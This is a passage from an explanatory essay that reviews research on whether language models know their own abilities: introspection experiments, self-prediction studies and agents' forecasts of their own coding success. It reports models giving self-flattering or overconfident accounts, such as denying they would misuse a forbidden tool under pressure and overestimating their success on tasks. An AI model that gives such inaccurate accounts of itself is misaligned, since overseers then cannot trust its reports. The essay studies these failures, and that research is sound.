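| Writing ideas that look novel | Si and colleagues, proposals only | 79 researchers | AI ideas rated more novel | 2024 |
| Writing ideas that work | Si and colleagues, after execution | 58 researchers | AI ideas lost their lead | 2025 |
| Asking non-obvious questions | Sinhahajari and colleagues | Two models | GPT-5.5 preferred in 82% and 52% of cases | 2026 |
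| Asking non-obvious questions | Sinhahajari and colleagues | Two experts | GPT-5.5 preferred in 14% and 38% of cases | 2026 |
| Anticipating later research | Liu and colleagues | A model, using later papers | 407 of 3,000 proposals did | 2026 |
| Inventing a training method | Owen and Bye | Measured performance | 15% of the human method's gain | October 2026 |
| Writing short literary excerpts, prompted | Chakrabarty and colleagues, quality | 28 trained readers | AI text chosen 27% of the time | 2025 |
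| Writing short literary excerpts, prompted | Chakrabarty and colleagues, quality | 516 general readers | AI text chosen 57% of the time | 2025 |
| Writing short literary excerpts, fine-tuned | Chakrabarty and colleagues, quality | The same two groups | AI text chosen 58% and 70% of the time | 2025 |

"Weak at generating new scientific hypotheses" is a fair description of late-2026 models if it means choosing a direction worth pursuing and sticking with it until it works, judged against good published research, but not if it means writing proposals that experts find novel, which an AI agent could already do in 2024. "Strong at persuasive fiction" is accurate for short passages and general readers, and for trained readers once the model has been fine-tuned. Whether the fiction is persuasive needs separate evidence.

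The comparison between research and fiction is less reliable than the findings on either one. The fiction results come from 2024 models and the harshest research results from 2026 models, so they don't describe the abilities of a single model. The standards also differ, because several of the research tests compared the models with successful published papers, while the fiction test compared them with talented graduates writing a page on request. If the models were compared with a typical student's first research idea and a finished prize-winning novel instead, they might well look better at research than at fiction.

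## What a model draws on when asked what it can do

Suppose a user asks the model in the running example about its strengths, and it replies that it writes persuasive fiction well but struggles to come up with new scientific hypotheses. That reply could have come from text about earlier AI systems, training that taught the model how to describe itself, a line in its instructions, or the user's wording. It could also have come from an internal signal about how the model works. Only the internal signal would count as privileged access, because an outsider could reach the same answer by reading the same text and instructions.

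### Text about earlier systems

A language model learns mostly from text that people wrote before the model existed. That text contains a great deal about AI, from benchmark results to jokes about chatbots that can't count, but it describes older systems. A model that relies on it will describe its predecessors' abilities as its own, and because models have improved quickly, it will tend to understate what it can do.

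Variengien (2026), in *LLMs don't know who they are*, found signs of this in what he calls quick experiments, posted on 5 December. He asked the latest Claude and OpenAI models which model they were, and let them spread probability over several guesses. He left out the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer puts before a conversation. The models named the right family, such as Claude or ChatGPT, but did not know their tier (Haiku, Sonnet or Opus, for example) or version.

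Models were also bad at estimating their scores on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines benchmarks into one scale. Recent models guessed too low. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models available, and Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's small models, gave similar estimates.

An index score is hard for a model to estimate, though, because it has to know both how able it is and which score matches that ability. The highest scores on the index are newer than its training text, so it could have a fair idea of what it can do and still guess too low because it had never read about a score that high. This explains the similar estimates from Fable and Haiku less easily, since not knowing the scale would lower both guesses but wouldn't necessarily erase the gap between them.

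Variengien then gave the models web access and the ability to run code so that they could test themselves, but their estimates barely changed. Most of the changes came from models working out when their training data ended and concluding that they must have been released after that date. This inference is sensible, but anyone who knew the date could make it.

He tentatively suggests that outside evidence, such as what people wrote about earlier frontier models, shapes a model's beliefs about itself more than its own behaviour does. Models go through millions of training episodes on very hard tasks and seem to retain no memory of how well they did. His explanation fits the results, but the models may instead have tested themselves badly or been unable to convert "I solved these problems" into an index score. One short session is also weak evidence of what a model would do with a long record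 of its results.

### Training and instructions

A model that has only learned to continue text has no fixed character. *The many masks LLMs wear*, from Understanding AI, explains that such a model picks up many roles from its training text, and that later training teaches it to play one of them nearly all the time, usually a friendly assistant. Along with the role, a model can learn things to say about itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), a study from Anthropic, gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself a transformer-based language model because training taught it to, without inspecting its own architecture. A stock admission such as "I sometimes make arithmetic errors" could have the same origin, and a model could keep repeating it after it has stopped making those errors.

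Training can also affect how willing a model is to talk about itself. Some older Claude models that Lindsey tested were reluctant to take part in introspective exercises, and variants trained to avoid refusals did better. A model's modest answer about its creativity might therefore reflect how it was trained to talk about itself more than a lack of creativity.

In an ordinary chat product, the system prompt supplies some of what Variengien's models lacked. 16x Eval reports that OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, had to add a default message with the model's name after users reported confused answers about identity. But a name is useful only if the model's training data included something about the model with that name. A newly released model's training data contains almost nothing about it, so the model can infer little more from its name than its family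 and perhaps that it is newer than the versions in that data.

What a prompt says about a model's identity can also change its behaviour. *The Artificial Self* reports that telling an AI to adopt a different identity, such as a persona or a whole family of models, can shift how it acts as much as giving it different goals. A developer who writes "you are a cautious research assistant" may get a model that both describes itself as cautious and behaves more cautiously, so the match would be poor evidence that the model had examined itself.

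### Taking the self out of the question

Blandfort and Pawar did the most thorough work on separating these influences. They tested nine models from six labs, ran three of them both with and without reasoning, and changed one part of the question at a time.

Each of the nine evaluations is divided into conditions, with a measured rate for how often the model shows the tested behavior in each. In the evaluation of caving to pushback, a condition is an exam subject, and the rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer when a user insists on a wrong one. A prediction method must predict a rate for every condition, and its score is the correlation between the predicted and measured rates. The score therefore rewards identifying where the model caves more often, even if the predictions are too high or too low overall. A method that predicts the same rate for every condition scores zero,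 as Llama 3.3 70B did when it was asked how often it would cave and answered 0% for every subject.

Blandfort and Pawar chose the settings for each method using one part of the data and scored the method on a separate part. They also dropped cases where the measured behaviour was too noisy or too nearly constant to predict.

The important controls test how well a model's behaviour can be predicted without its answers about itself. The researchers asked each model the same questions about "capable AI agents in general". They also checked whether other models' answers about themselves, or other models' measured behaviour, predicted this model's behaviour. If a model draws on knowledge of itself, its answers about itself should at least predict its behaviour better than its answers about AI agents in general.

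| Basis for the prediction | All nine evaluations | Exam subjects only |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation; model asked about itself | +0.04 | +0.06 |
| Description; model asked about AI agents in general | +0.16 | +0.10 |
| Two descriptions; model picks where it would do the thing more | +0.22 | +0.29 |
| Model's own past results; model predicts the rest | +0.19 | +0.10 |
| The same past results; another model predicts the rest | +0.28 | +0.19 |
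| Exact test items; model asked about itself | +0.24 | +0.43 |
| Exact test items; model asked about AI agents in general | +0.28 | +0.40 |
| Exact test items; average of other models' answers about themselves | +0.35 | +0.62 |
| Other models' measured results | +0.53 | +0.83 |

When the models saw the exact items, their overall score rose from +0.04 to +0.24. When they were asked about AI agents in general, with the same items in view, they scored +0.28, which is not detectably different. The models were getting their information from the items, and their accuracy did not detectably depend on whether they were predicting themselves or some other capable agent.

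The +0.35 for other models' answers somewhat overstates the evidence against self-knowledge, because it averages answers from many models, which cancels out individual errors. A better check compares each model's answers separately with its own behaviour and with other models' behaviour. The answers correlated at +0.27 with the model's own behaviour and at +0.25 with other models' behaviour.

The pattern was similar when models were shown their past results. A model that saw its own measured rates for some conditions and predicted the others scored +0.19, while Claude Sonnet 4, reading the same record as an outside analyst, scored +0.28. Any private knowledge the models had beyond the record didn't help them outperform the outside analyst.

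All this suggests that the models' self-reports are generic, meaning they fit AI assistants in general rather than the particular model. Frontier models' self-reports scored only 0.02 higher than smaller models' on the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, though the uncertainty doesn't rule out a modest improvement. Reasoning helped two of the three frontier models predict their behaviour on specific items, but it also helped them answer the generic question.

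The word "you" did consistently make the models' estimates more favorable to themselves. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, their estimates for themselves were on average 15 percentage points lower than for a generic agent. On exam subjects, where a high rate is good, their estimates for themselves were higher. When Blandfort and Pawar asked models whether they would misuse a forbidden tool under pressure, the models almost always denied it, and their answers scored 0.00. The generic version of the question scored +0.26. The models had some idea of when an AI agent would misuse the tool, but they didn't apply it to themselves when asked directly.

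### Why exam results are a weak test of self-knowledge

The exam column comes closest to measuring knowledge of ability. The evaluation uses 57 subjects from the MMLU benchmark, with 20 questions in each, and Blandfort and Pawar kept 23 of them for the final scoring. Self-reports scored +0.06, while the average of other models' measured results, which requires no input from the model in question, scored +0.83.

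This looks like a crushing defeat for self-reports, but it is weaker evidence about self-knowledge than it seems. To estimate how much a model could know about itself in particular, Blandfort and Pawar calculated

$$\text{model-specific share} = 1 - \left(\frac{r_{\text{pool}}}{c}\right)^2.$$

Here $r_{\text{pool}}$ is the correlation between a model's measured results and the average of the other models' results. The ceiling $c$ is the highest correlation a perfect predictor could reach, which is below 1 because 20 questions measure a subject's accuracy imprecisely. For exam subjects, the share of about 0.04 and an $r_{\text{pool}}$ of 0.83 imply a ceiling of roughly 0.85. A model with perfect knowledge of its own strengths would therefore score only about 0.02 higher than an outsider who knew just the other models' results.

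So an experiment on exam subjects can hardly detect self-knowledge even if it exists. The results for behaviour are more telling. In an evaluation where agents had to follow an airline's policies while a customer pressed them to break the rules, about 0.97 of the reliable variation was specific to the model. Other models' behaviour was no guide (−0.09). The models' self-reports scored +0.01, and seeing the opening of each task raised that only to +0.11. There was a lot for a model to know about itself, and almost none of it appeared in what the models said. (The evidence isn't as strong as the 0.97 suggests, because each model faced only seven scored conditions and some stable habits may be impossible for any model to report.)

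The +0.06 does show a different failure. A decent general idea of what AI systems find hard would have been enough for a high score, but the models didn't show even that when given only a description of the subject. They did better (+0.29) when they chose which of two subjects they would score higher in, so part of the difficulty may lie in turning a vague impression into a percentage. They did better still when they saw the questions.

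Models may differ more on hypotheses and fiction than on exam subjects. But if every current model is better at fiction than at hypotheses, a model can give the right answer about itself by describing AI in general. A developer could rely on that answer but couldn't use it to choose between models.

### Predicting one's own output

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) makes the classic case for privileged access. It defines a model as knowing a fact through introspection if the model reports the fact correctly and a stronger model, with access to the first model's training data, does not. One of its examples is the statement "I am bad at 3-digit multiplication". If the model had received a lot of negative feedback on its multiplication, the statement probably wouldn't be introspective, because another model could draw the same conclusion from that feedback. The statement could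 be introspective if the model had received no such feedback.

Their experiments tested whether a model could predict something simpler than its ability, such as the second character of its answer to a prompt or whether that answer would be an even number. The model had to predict this without writing out its reasoning. Before training on examples of their own behaviour, models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. After this training, GPT-4o's accuracy on new datasets rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

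Binder and colleagues then trained other models on the same facts. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own answers 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted them, even though GPT-4o was generally more capable. When they changed a model's behaviour with further training, its predictions about itself changed to match.

One proposed explanation is self-simulation, in which the model internally computes the answer it would give, then reports only a property of that answer. This could work when the answer is a single character or number, but it is much less promising for a long piece of work. The models struggled when a prediction required reasoning over long outputs such as a story. Whether a story will persuade its readers, for example, depends on events the model hasn't written when it is asked.

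Simulation is also limited because a model might predict that it will answer "B" without being able to predict whether B is correct. Blandfort and Pawar make this point about their own exam evaluation, where the score depends on the answer key as well as on the model's response. Similarly, even if privileged access to its own output let a model predict its hypothesis word for word, that access wouldn't show whether an expert would find the hypothesis new or an experiment would support it.

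Other researchers doubt that these experiments show introspection. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that models with different training differ in many ways, which could explain why one predicts itself better than another predicts it. Lindsey summarizes the objection as saying that models predict similar models better, and a model is most similar to itself. The 2025 paper compared models' judgments about language, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, with the probabilities the models assign to sentences. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a model's judgments tracked its own probabilities no better than they tracked other models'.

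If similarity fully explains the self-prediction advantage, the advantage is real, but a near copy of the model would share it. A developer could learn just as much by asking the copy.

Some evidence also suggests that models can report habits they acquired in training. Lindsey describes experiments in which models trained to make risky choices called themselves risk-seeking. In others, researchers trained GPT-4o to make decisions using randomly generated weights, and it reported those weights accurately without seeing its own choices. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that this second experiment controls well for clues in the input, but note that the model may be reporting stored knowledge instead of monitoring itself as it works. Stored knowledge would be enough for a model to report its capabilities. However, these experiments cover only how a model decides,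 and its success rate also depends on whether its decisions are right.

### Signals of familiarity

One internal signal is relevant to whether a model will succeed. Lindsey cites a case study in which the mechanism that detects whether a model recognizes a person or thing worked separately from the mechanisms that retrieve facts about it. A model with such a mechanism can say that it doesn't know someone without first trying and failing to recall facts about them. Lindsey doesn't consider this introspection, since the model isn't examining its own activations, but an agent could still use the signal.

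However, familiarity can mislead, because a name may be familiar when the particular fact is missing. Singh and colleagues cite research showing that people also judge their own memory by shallow cues such as familiarity. There is evidence of a familiarity signal for names, but no comparable evidence of one for kinds of task. Similarly, Ashuach and colleagues found that a model's own activations gave an advantage for facts but not for mathematics. If a model used familiarity to judge its hypotheses, it might be most confident in fields it had read a lot about, where a new idea could be hardest to find.

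A model with a good internal sense of its own work might also recognise its own writing. *Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested whether ten models could distinguish their own text from other models'. Blandfort and Pawar describe the result as a consistent failure, with accuracy rarely above chance, though they mention earlier studies that found some recognition. A model that can't recognise its own story has little basis for claims about how its fiction differs from anyone else's.

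### Injected thoughts

Lindsey tried to test introspection more directly, by adding a pattern to the model's activations and asking whether it could detect the change. To get a pattern for a word such as "dust", Lindsey recorded the activations as Claude processed the prompt "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey then told Claude that a researcher could inject thoughts into its mind and that some trials would contain an injection. In some trials, Lindsey added the pattern to Claude's activations and asked what it detected.

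With the best injection strength and location in the network, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the word, so it couldn't infer the injection from its own output. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the standard Claude models claimed to detect one. Injections didn't make the model more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions.

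In another experiment, which didn't ask the model about injected thoughts, Lindsey forced it to reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread", then asked whether it had meant to say that. Normally the model called the word an accident. If Lindsey had injected the pattern for "bread" into the activations before the forced reply, the model was more likely to accept the word as intended, and sometimes invented a reason for having thought of it. The model apparently used some trace of its earlier processing to judge whether it had meant to say the word. This ability is closer to something an agent might need than reporting injected thoughts is, because an agent might have to distinguish its own decision from text that someone else inserted.

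Lindsey counts a report as introspective only if it is accurate, depends on the internal state it describes, and doesn't rely on the model reading its own output. The model must also internally represent the state as a state, not just have an urge to say the word. Lindsey did not directly demonstrate this last condition, and says introspection usually fails. Opus 4.1 is also well behind the models of late 2026, so the 20% figure doesn't estimate what current models can do.

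### The case against introspection

Singh and colleagues argue that such experiments have to rule out two simpler explanations. The model may be using clues in its input, or it may be reacting to its internal state without representing that state as its own.

Clues in the input explain one group of earlier results well. In those experiments, researchers derived labels from a model's activations, showed the model some labelled examples and asked it to label new ones. One set of labels captured how strongly a model favoured a fact it knew, such as that Paris is the capital of France, over a false claim in the prompt, such as that the capital is Rome. The models got between 42% and 54% of these labels right. Singh and colleagues then trained simple classifiers on only the initial representations of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", before the network had processed them in context. These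 classifiers got between 50% and 57% right, which suggests that a model could predict the labels from the input without examining its own activations.

In a second case, the models predicted the labels given by a probe trained to recognise descriptions of unethical acts, and their accuracy was well above chance. When Singh and colleagues trained the probe on shuffled labels, so that its output no longer matched anything about ethics, the models did little better than always guessing the more common label.

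Input clues can't explain Lindsey's result in the same way, because the injected pattern appears nowhere in the prompt. Singh and colleagues accept that this experiment requires access to internal states, but object that the model may be detecting only that something is odd, not that anyone has altered its activations. To test this, they added trials in which they left the activations alone and used the prompt to tell the model it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had both reproduced Lindsey's pattern in the original two-way test, also labelled many of these trials as injected thoughts. When given a separate option for manipulation through the text, they still couldn't distinguish it from injection.

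Part of this failure may come from the question. A prompt that says "you are obsessed with X" does give the model a thought, so calling it an injected thought is understandable when the only other option is that nothing happened. The version with a separate option for text is better evidence. Neither version used Claude, because outsiders can't inject patterns into Anthropic's models. Singh and colleagues conclude that the existing experiments haven't established that models can introspect, not that models can't.

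Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, also find that models can detect an injection without identifying it. Models need fewer tokens (pieces of text) to detect that something has happened than to name the right concept, and their wrong guesses come earlier than their right ones. Unlike Singh and colleagues, Lederman and Mahowald regard this as a kind of introspection that registers a disturbance but not its content.

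In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) reran a year of these injection experiments on a wide range of models. He calls the results "fairly messy" and thinks that other factors account for much of the apparent introspection. He also notes that the most plausible candidates for introspection are the leading companies' own models, which outsiders can't examine in this way.

For an agent deciding what to attempt, what the signal contains matters more than whether it counts as introspection. A vague sense that something is unusual could be useful if it appeared whenever a task was going badly. But the agent couldn't tell from this whether it was bad at hypotheses or just facing an oddly worded prompt, and these experiments didn't test whether the signal predicts failure.

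### What a decisive test would need

A test of whether a model has privileged access to its own abilities would have to be one it couldn't pass by describing AI in general. Researchers could train two copies of the same model, one until it was clearly better at writing hypotheses than fiction and the other until the reverse was true, and confirm the differences with tests. They would then ask each copy which of the two it does better, using the same prompt and giving neither copy a name. If both copies were describing AI in general, they would give the same answer, and one of them would be wrong.

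With one pair, guessing would get both answers right a quarter of the time. With ten pairs, each trained on a different combination of skills, guessing would get at least 15 of the 20 answers right only about 2% of the time.

Even a perfect score wouldn't settle the matter, because the copy might infer the answer from its training. If it had just read thousands of short stories, it could infer that someone wanted it to write fiction. The researchers would therefore need to compare it with an outside model that had the same training examples, as Binder and colleagues' definition requires. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, by Song, Lederman and colleagues, also requires the model to be more reliable about itself than any method a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. In the paper's experiments, models reasoning about their temperature (the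 setting that controls how random their output is) could appear to introspect without meeting that standard. The limit on computation matters particularly for questions about ability, because a model could secretly attempt the task before answering, and an outsider could run the same test.

The question should also be asked in a way that gives fluent talk no advantage. Ackerman's *Introspection in LLMs* borrows from research on animals, which can't describe their mental states, and has models show what they know through arbitrary actions. For instance, the copies could choose which of two tasks to do for points, with no mention of strengths or weaknesses.

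Singh and colleagues and *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) both argue that behaviour alone might still leave the mechanism in doubt. If researchers found an internal signal that seemed to carry the copy's estimate of its own ability, they could alter the signal and leave the ability intact. The copy's description of its ability should then change while its test results stay the same. If they damaged the ability instead, the description should change to match, before the copy had been exposed to any of its new failures.

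Deliberately trained copies are artificial, so the researchers would have to repeat the comparison with ordinary models, on kinds of task where those models' strengths differ. Exam subjects would be a poor choice. Long creative and scientific work might be better, but someone would first have to measure each model's success at it accurately enough to know the right answer.

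## Predicting success before, during and after a task

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent doing a job like fixing an error in a login service. Before the agent wrote any code, a model that had read the problem report and the existing code gave it a 72% chance of success. The estimate rose to 78% partway through the work and 92% once the patch (the proposed change to the code) was finished. When the model had to look for bugs, the estimate was still 85%, but the patch failed.

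One failure proves little, since a perfect forecaster who says 92% will still be wrong about one time in twelve. Judging such forecasts takes many tasks and a definition of what they should predict. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) gives one. At each step $t$ of a task, the stated confidence $c_t$ should match the probability that the whole attempt will succeed, given everything that has happened so far, $h_t$:

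$$c_t \approx P(Y = 1 \mid h_t)$$

where $Y$ is 1 if the agent eventually solves the task and 0 if it doesn't. The target is eventual success because a long task has many valid routes, so it often makes no sense to ask whether a single step was "correct".

This definition implies a simple check. Averaged over all tasks, the right probabilities equal the overall success rate, however much or little the forecaster has seen:

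$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(Y = 1 \mid h_t)\big] = P(Y = 1)$$

If an agent solves 35% of its tasks, good estimates of its chance of success should average 35% before it starts, halfway through and at the end. New information should spread the estimates out, raising some and lowering others, without changing the average. If the average changes as the work goes on, the estimates must be wrong at some stage.

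### Before the attempt

Before starting a task, a model can base its prediction only on the task description and its general idea of what it can do. Barkan and colleagues tested such predictions on 1,140 tasks from BigCodeBench, a set of short Python problems. The model read each problem and gave a percentage chance of solving it in one attempt. It wrote the code in a separate conversation. The researchers warned the model in the prompt that wrongly predicting success could lead to "a very costly mistake" and told it to think very carefully.

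All the models overestimated their success, but most did better than chance at telling the problems they would solve from the ones they would fail. Barkan and colleagues also ordered the models in each of three families (Llama, GPT and Claude) by their scores on general benchmarks, to see whether more capable models predicted better. Only the Claude models improved with capability. Their overconfidence fell steadily and their AUROC seemed to rise, though most of them still had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models.

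Falling overconfidence alone is weak evidence of better self-knowledge. A model that always estimates an 80% chance of success becomes less overconfident as it solves more problems, even if its self-knowledge hasn't improved. The rise in AUROC is stronger evidence, because giving the same estimate every time would leave AUROC unchanged.

In this experiment, Barkan and colleagues switched off private reasoning so that no model could write the function before giving its percentage. This limits the results to models answering without any deliberation, which is often not how people use them.

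A longer task avoids the problem, because a model can't privately fix code it hasn't read. Kaddour and colleagues tested this stage on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where agents have to change real software projects. The average solution changes 107 lines across four files. The model making the forecast could read the project but couldn't edit files or run code. GPT-5.2-Codex put its chance of success at 70% on average and succeeded on 35% of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 64% and succeeded on 27%. Gemini 3 Pro predicted 99% and succeeded on 22%, so its forecasts could hardly vary from task to task.

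Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) found in *Blind Spots* that a stronger model made smaller errors in predicting its own success. They tested agents that use a computer's command line to write code, configure systems and process data. GLM-5.2, one of the strongest models with public weights, overestimated its success by 13 percentage points on one benchmark and 15 on a harder one. Two small models overestimated theirs by 22 to 41 points. All three models lowered their predictions on the harder benchmark, but by less than their success rates fell.

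Even GLM-5.2's predictions weren't much use for choosing between tasks. It solved 72.8% of attempts on the easier benchmark, and its Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.21. Predicting 72.8% for every task would have scored 0.20 or better. In one example, a task that involved a web service with login tokens, GLM-5.2 and the small model Qwen3.5-9B both gave themselves an 88% chance. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. Both models may have based their predictions on how hard the task looked and given little weight to their own ability.

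### While the work is under way

As an agent works on a task, it finds the relevant files or fails to, and it sees error messages and test results. Barkan and colleagues expected this information to improve its estimates of whether it would succeed. They gave ten OpenAI and Claude models 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark similar to SWE-bench Pro but easier, with a limit of 70 tool calls (actions such as running a command) per task. After every call, the model estimated its chance of eventually fixing the issue. They told the models that accurate estimates mattered more than solving the task.

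All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became substantially less overconfident. By the check above, average confidence should not have changed in either case, though GPT-4o's did move closer to its actual success rate.

The families also differed in discrimination. AUROC rose as the work went on in all the OpenAI models except GPT-5.1 with reasoning switched on. In the Sonnet models it rose early and then fell below where it had started. According to Barkan and colleagues, AUROC rose at first because the Sonnet models quickly gained confidence on tasks they went on to solve, which separated those tasks from the rest. It then fell because their confidence on the tasks they would fail, which rose more slowly, eventually caught up.

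Several Sonnet models regained some ability to tell their successes from their failures when asked to reflect on the finished work. But only four of the ten models were significantly better at this after submitting their work than after their first tool call: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and GPT-5.1 without reasoning. Models that reasoned privately did no better than the others. This surprised Barkan and colleagues, who had expected training in reasoning to encourage models to notice and correct their mistakes.

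Kaddour and colleagues asked a second agent running on the same model for its confidence, rather than asking the agent doing the task. They gave the second agent a record of the work so far at 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through. The table shows the average prediction and the AUROC at each stage.

| Stage | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
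| Before the attempt | 70% / 0.62 | 99% / 0.53 | 64% / 0.64 |
| 25% of the way through | 67% / 0.53 | 87% / 0.49 | 58% / 0.62 |
| 50% | 63% / 0.51 | 80% / 0.64 | 37% / 0.52 |
| 75% | 47% / 0.53 | 67% / 0.64 | 17% / 0.52 |
| After, reviewing the patch | 73% / 0.58 | 77% / 0.51 | 61% / 0.55 |
| After, looking for bugs | 61% / 0.55 | 62% / 0.57 | 47% / 0.64 |

Confidence fell during the work on 71% of tasks for GPT-5.2-Codex and 97% for Claude Opus 4.5, a pattern Kaddour and colleagues call "cold feet". It fell about as far on the tasks the agents solved as on those they failed, so a drop gives a developer little reason to stop an attempt early. The only statistically significant difference was for Claude, whose confidence fell more on its successes (46 points) than on its failures (38 points). Gemini's AUROC did rise from 0.49 to 0.64, but it solved only 22 tasks, so the rise could be luck.

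Claude's average estimates also fail the check badly. Across the same 100 attempts, the average was 17% three quarters of the way through and 61% once the patch was finished. The true success rate was 27% throughout, so the last quarter of the work can't justify such a large rise. However, the questions also changed between the two points. The earlier prompt asked about signs of confusion, which most unfinished work probably shows, while at the end the model saw a tidy patch.

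The models were asked different questions, which may also explain why confidence fell here but rose in the Sonnet models that Barkan and colleagues tested. The Sonnet models were judging their own work as they did it, and their tasks were easier.

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* warns that if estimates made during a task are given a single score for all steps of all tasks, that score reflects the depth and difficulty of the task as well as real foresight. If long attempts usually fail, for instance, an agent could get a respectable score by lowering its confidence one point per step, even if it knew nothing about its progress.

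Models may contain more information about their chances of success than their stated estimates convey. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) predicted agents' eventual success better from their activations than from surface-level measures of their output. The models were small and the tasks involved Bash, SQL and Python, so the result doesn't show that the same method would work on a large model midway through a day-long project.

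### After the work is done

In all three models that Kaddour and colleagues tested, AUROC was slightly higher for predictions made before the attempt than for those made after it. This is surprising because the reviewer can check a finished patch for actual mistakes, which ought to make it easier to judge than a plan.

A plausible patch may distract the reviewer from how hard the task was. In one case, an agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the attempt, the model estimated a 45% chance of success and identified the main risk, that the agent would have to know the exact name of a setting without looking it up. After seeing a sensible-looking patch, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

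The statistical evidence for this advantage is weak. GPT-5.2-Codex had an AUROC of 0.62 before the attempt (95% confidence interval 0.50 to 0.75) and 0.58 afterwards (0.46 to 0.70). Claude had 0.64 (0.49 to 0.78) before and 0.55 (0.42 to 0.67) afterwards. None of the three differences is significant. The AUROC was higher before the attempt in all three cases, but this would happen by chance one time in eight even if timing made no difference.

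On short questions, by contrast, a model's confidence usually separates right answers from wrong ones better after it has answered than before. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) compared the two on factual, logical and mathematical questions, with 1,800 examples of each kind. The improvement was clearest in mathematics, where the average AUROC for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 0.61 before answering to 0.77 afterwards. On logic questions, however, these two models did better before answering.

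The coding figures are uncertain enough that the two sets of results don't really conflict. A difference would also be plausible, because working through a maths problem can reveal that the method doesn't work, while a patch can look fine and still fail tests the reviewer has never seen. And Kale's models judged answers they had just given, whereas the reviewer in the coding study saw another agent's finished patch.

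The coding study does show how overconfident the reviewers were. On average, they predicted 73% success against an actual 35% for GPT-5.2-Codex, 77% against 22% for Gemini and 61% against 27% for Claude. Every method with a Brier score in Kaddour and colleagues' table did worse than the 0.25 a model would get by always predicting 50%. Asking more than one model didn't help much either. Before the attempt, all three models agreed on whether a task would succeed in 87% of cases, but they were right in only 13% of those cases.

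Kaddour and colleagues also used 25 tasks to check whether models were simply favouring their own work. GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own patches 23 points above Gemini's. But Gemini rated GPT's patches 19 points above its own, and GPT solved more tasks. Both models may have rated GPT's patches higher because they were better, while rating all the patches too highly.

### Asking for bugs

The simplest remedy Kaddour and colleagues tried was telling the reviewing model to look for bugs, missed cases and other ways the patch could fail before giving a probability. This lowered the average estimate by 12 to 15 points and gave the best calibration of the prompting methods they compared. It also raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52 per task.

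Asking a reviewer to look for bugs can work very well. In one task, an agent had to make a library website return a new kind of book identifier, and its patch failed. The ordinary reviewer saw a neat one-line addition and gave the patch an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer traced the data further, found that a later function would leave out the identifier, and gave the patch a 25% chance.

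Lower estimates aren't necessarily better informed, though. When most attempts fail, any method that lowers a model's estimates will improve its calibration. Kaddour and colleagues tested whether the reviewers had become better at telling working patches from failing ones by comparing how far the estimates fell on each kind.

| Model | Average fall on working patches | Average fall on failed patches | AUROC, ordinary review | AUROC, looking for bugs |
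|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.55 | 0.64 |

GPT's estimates fell almost equally on successful and failed patches, so searching for bugs made it more cautious but no better at telling the two apart. Gemini's and Claude's estimates fell further on the failed patches, as they should after a useful review. Neither result is statistically significant on its own.

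For GPT, a little arithmetic worked better than the extra review. Platt scaling takes a model's original score $s$ and converts it into a new probability,

$$p' = \sigma(\alpha s + \beta),$$

where $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function as in the capability formula and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are two numbers fitted to attempts with known results. It cut GPT's calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for bug-hunting.

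But the conversion couldn't improve discrimination. As long as $\alpha$ is positive, it keeps the tasks in the same order, so AUROC stays at 0.58. If the original scores barely predict which patches work, the fitted $\alpha$ will be close to zero and every patch will get a probability near 35%. Those probabilities are well calibrated but nearly useless for choosing which patches to accept.

Platt scaling needs a set of past attempts with known results. If those attempts were at similar tasks, it can easily correct a model's general optimism. Identifying which individual attempts failed takes new information, such as a test that a code patch fails.

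### People judging themselves on the same tasks

Overconfidence is common in people too. In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) had people and chatbots do the same tasks and judge their own performance. In two studies, both groups predicted American football results and Oscar winners. In three others, they estimated their scores before and after the main round of a drawing-recognition game like Pictionary, a trivia quiz, or a quiz about an unnamed university, with answers that weren't online. A short practice round with the correct answers came first, but the main round gave no feedback.

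| Game | Who | Correct | Predicted before | Estimated after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawings (out of 20) | People | 12.4 | 13.1 | 12.9 |
| | ChatGPT-4 | 12.5 | 13.2 | 16.1 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 |
| Trivia (out of 22) | People | 11.5 | 11.2 | 9.7 |
| | ChatGPT-4o | 13.8 | 17.1 | 17.2 |
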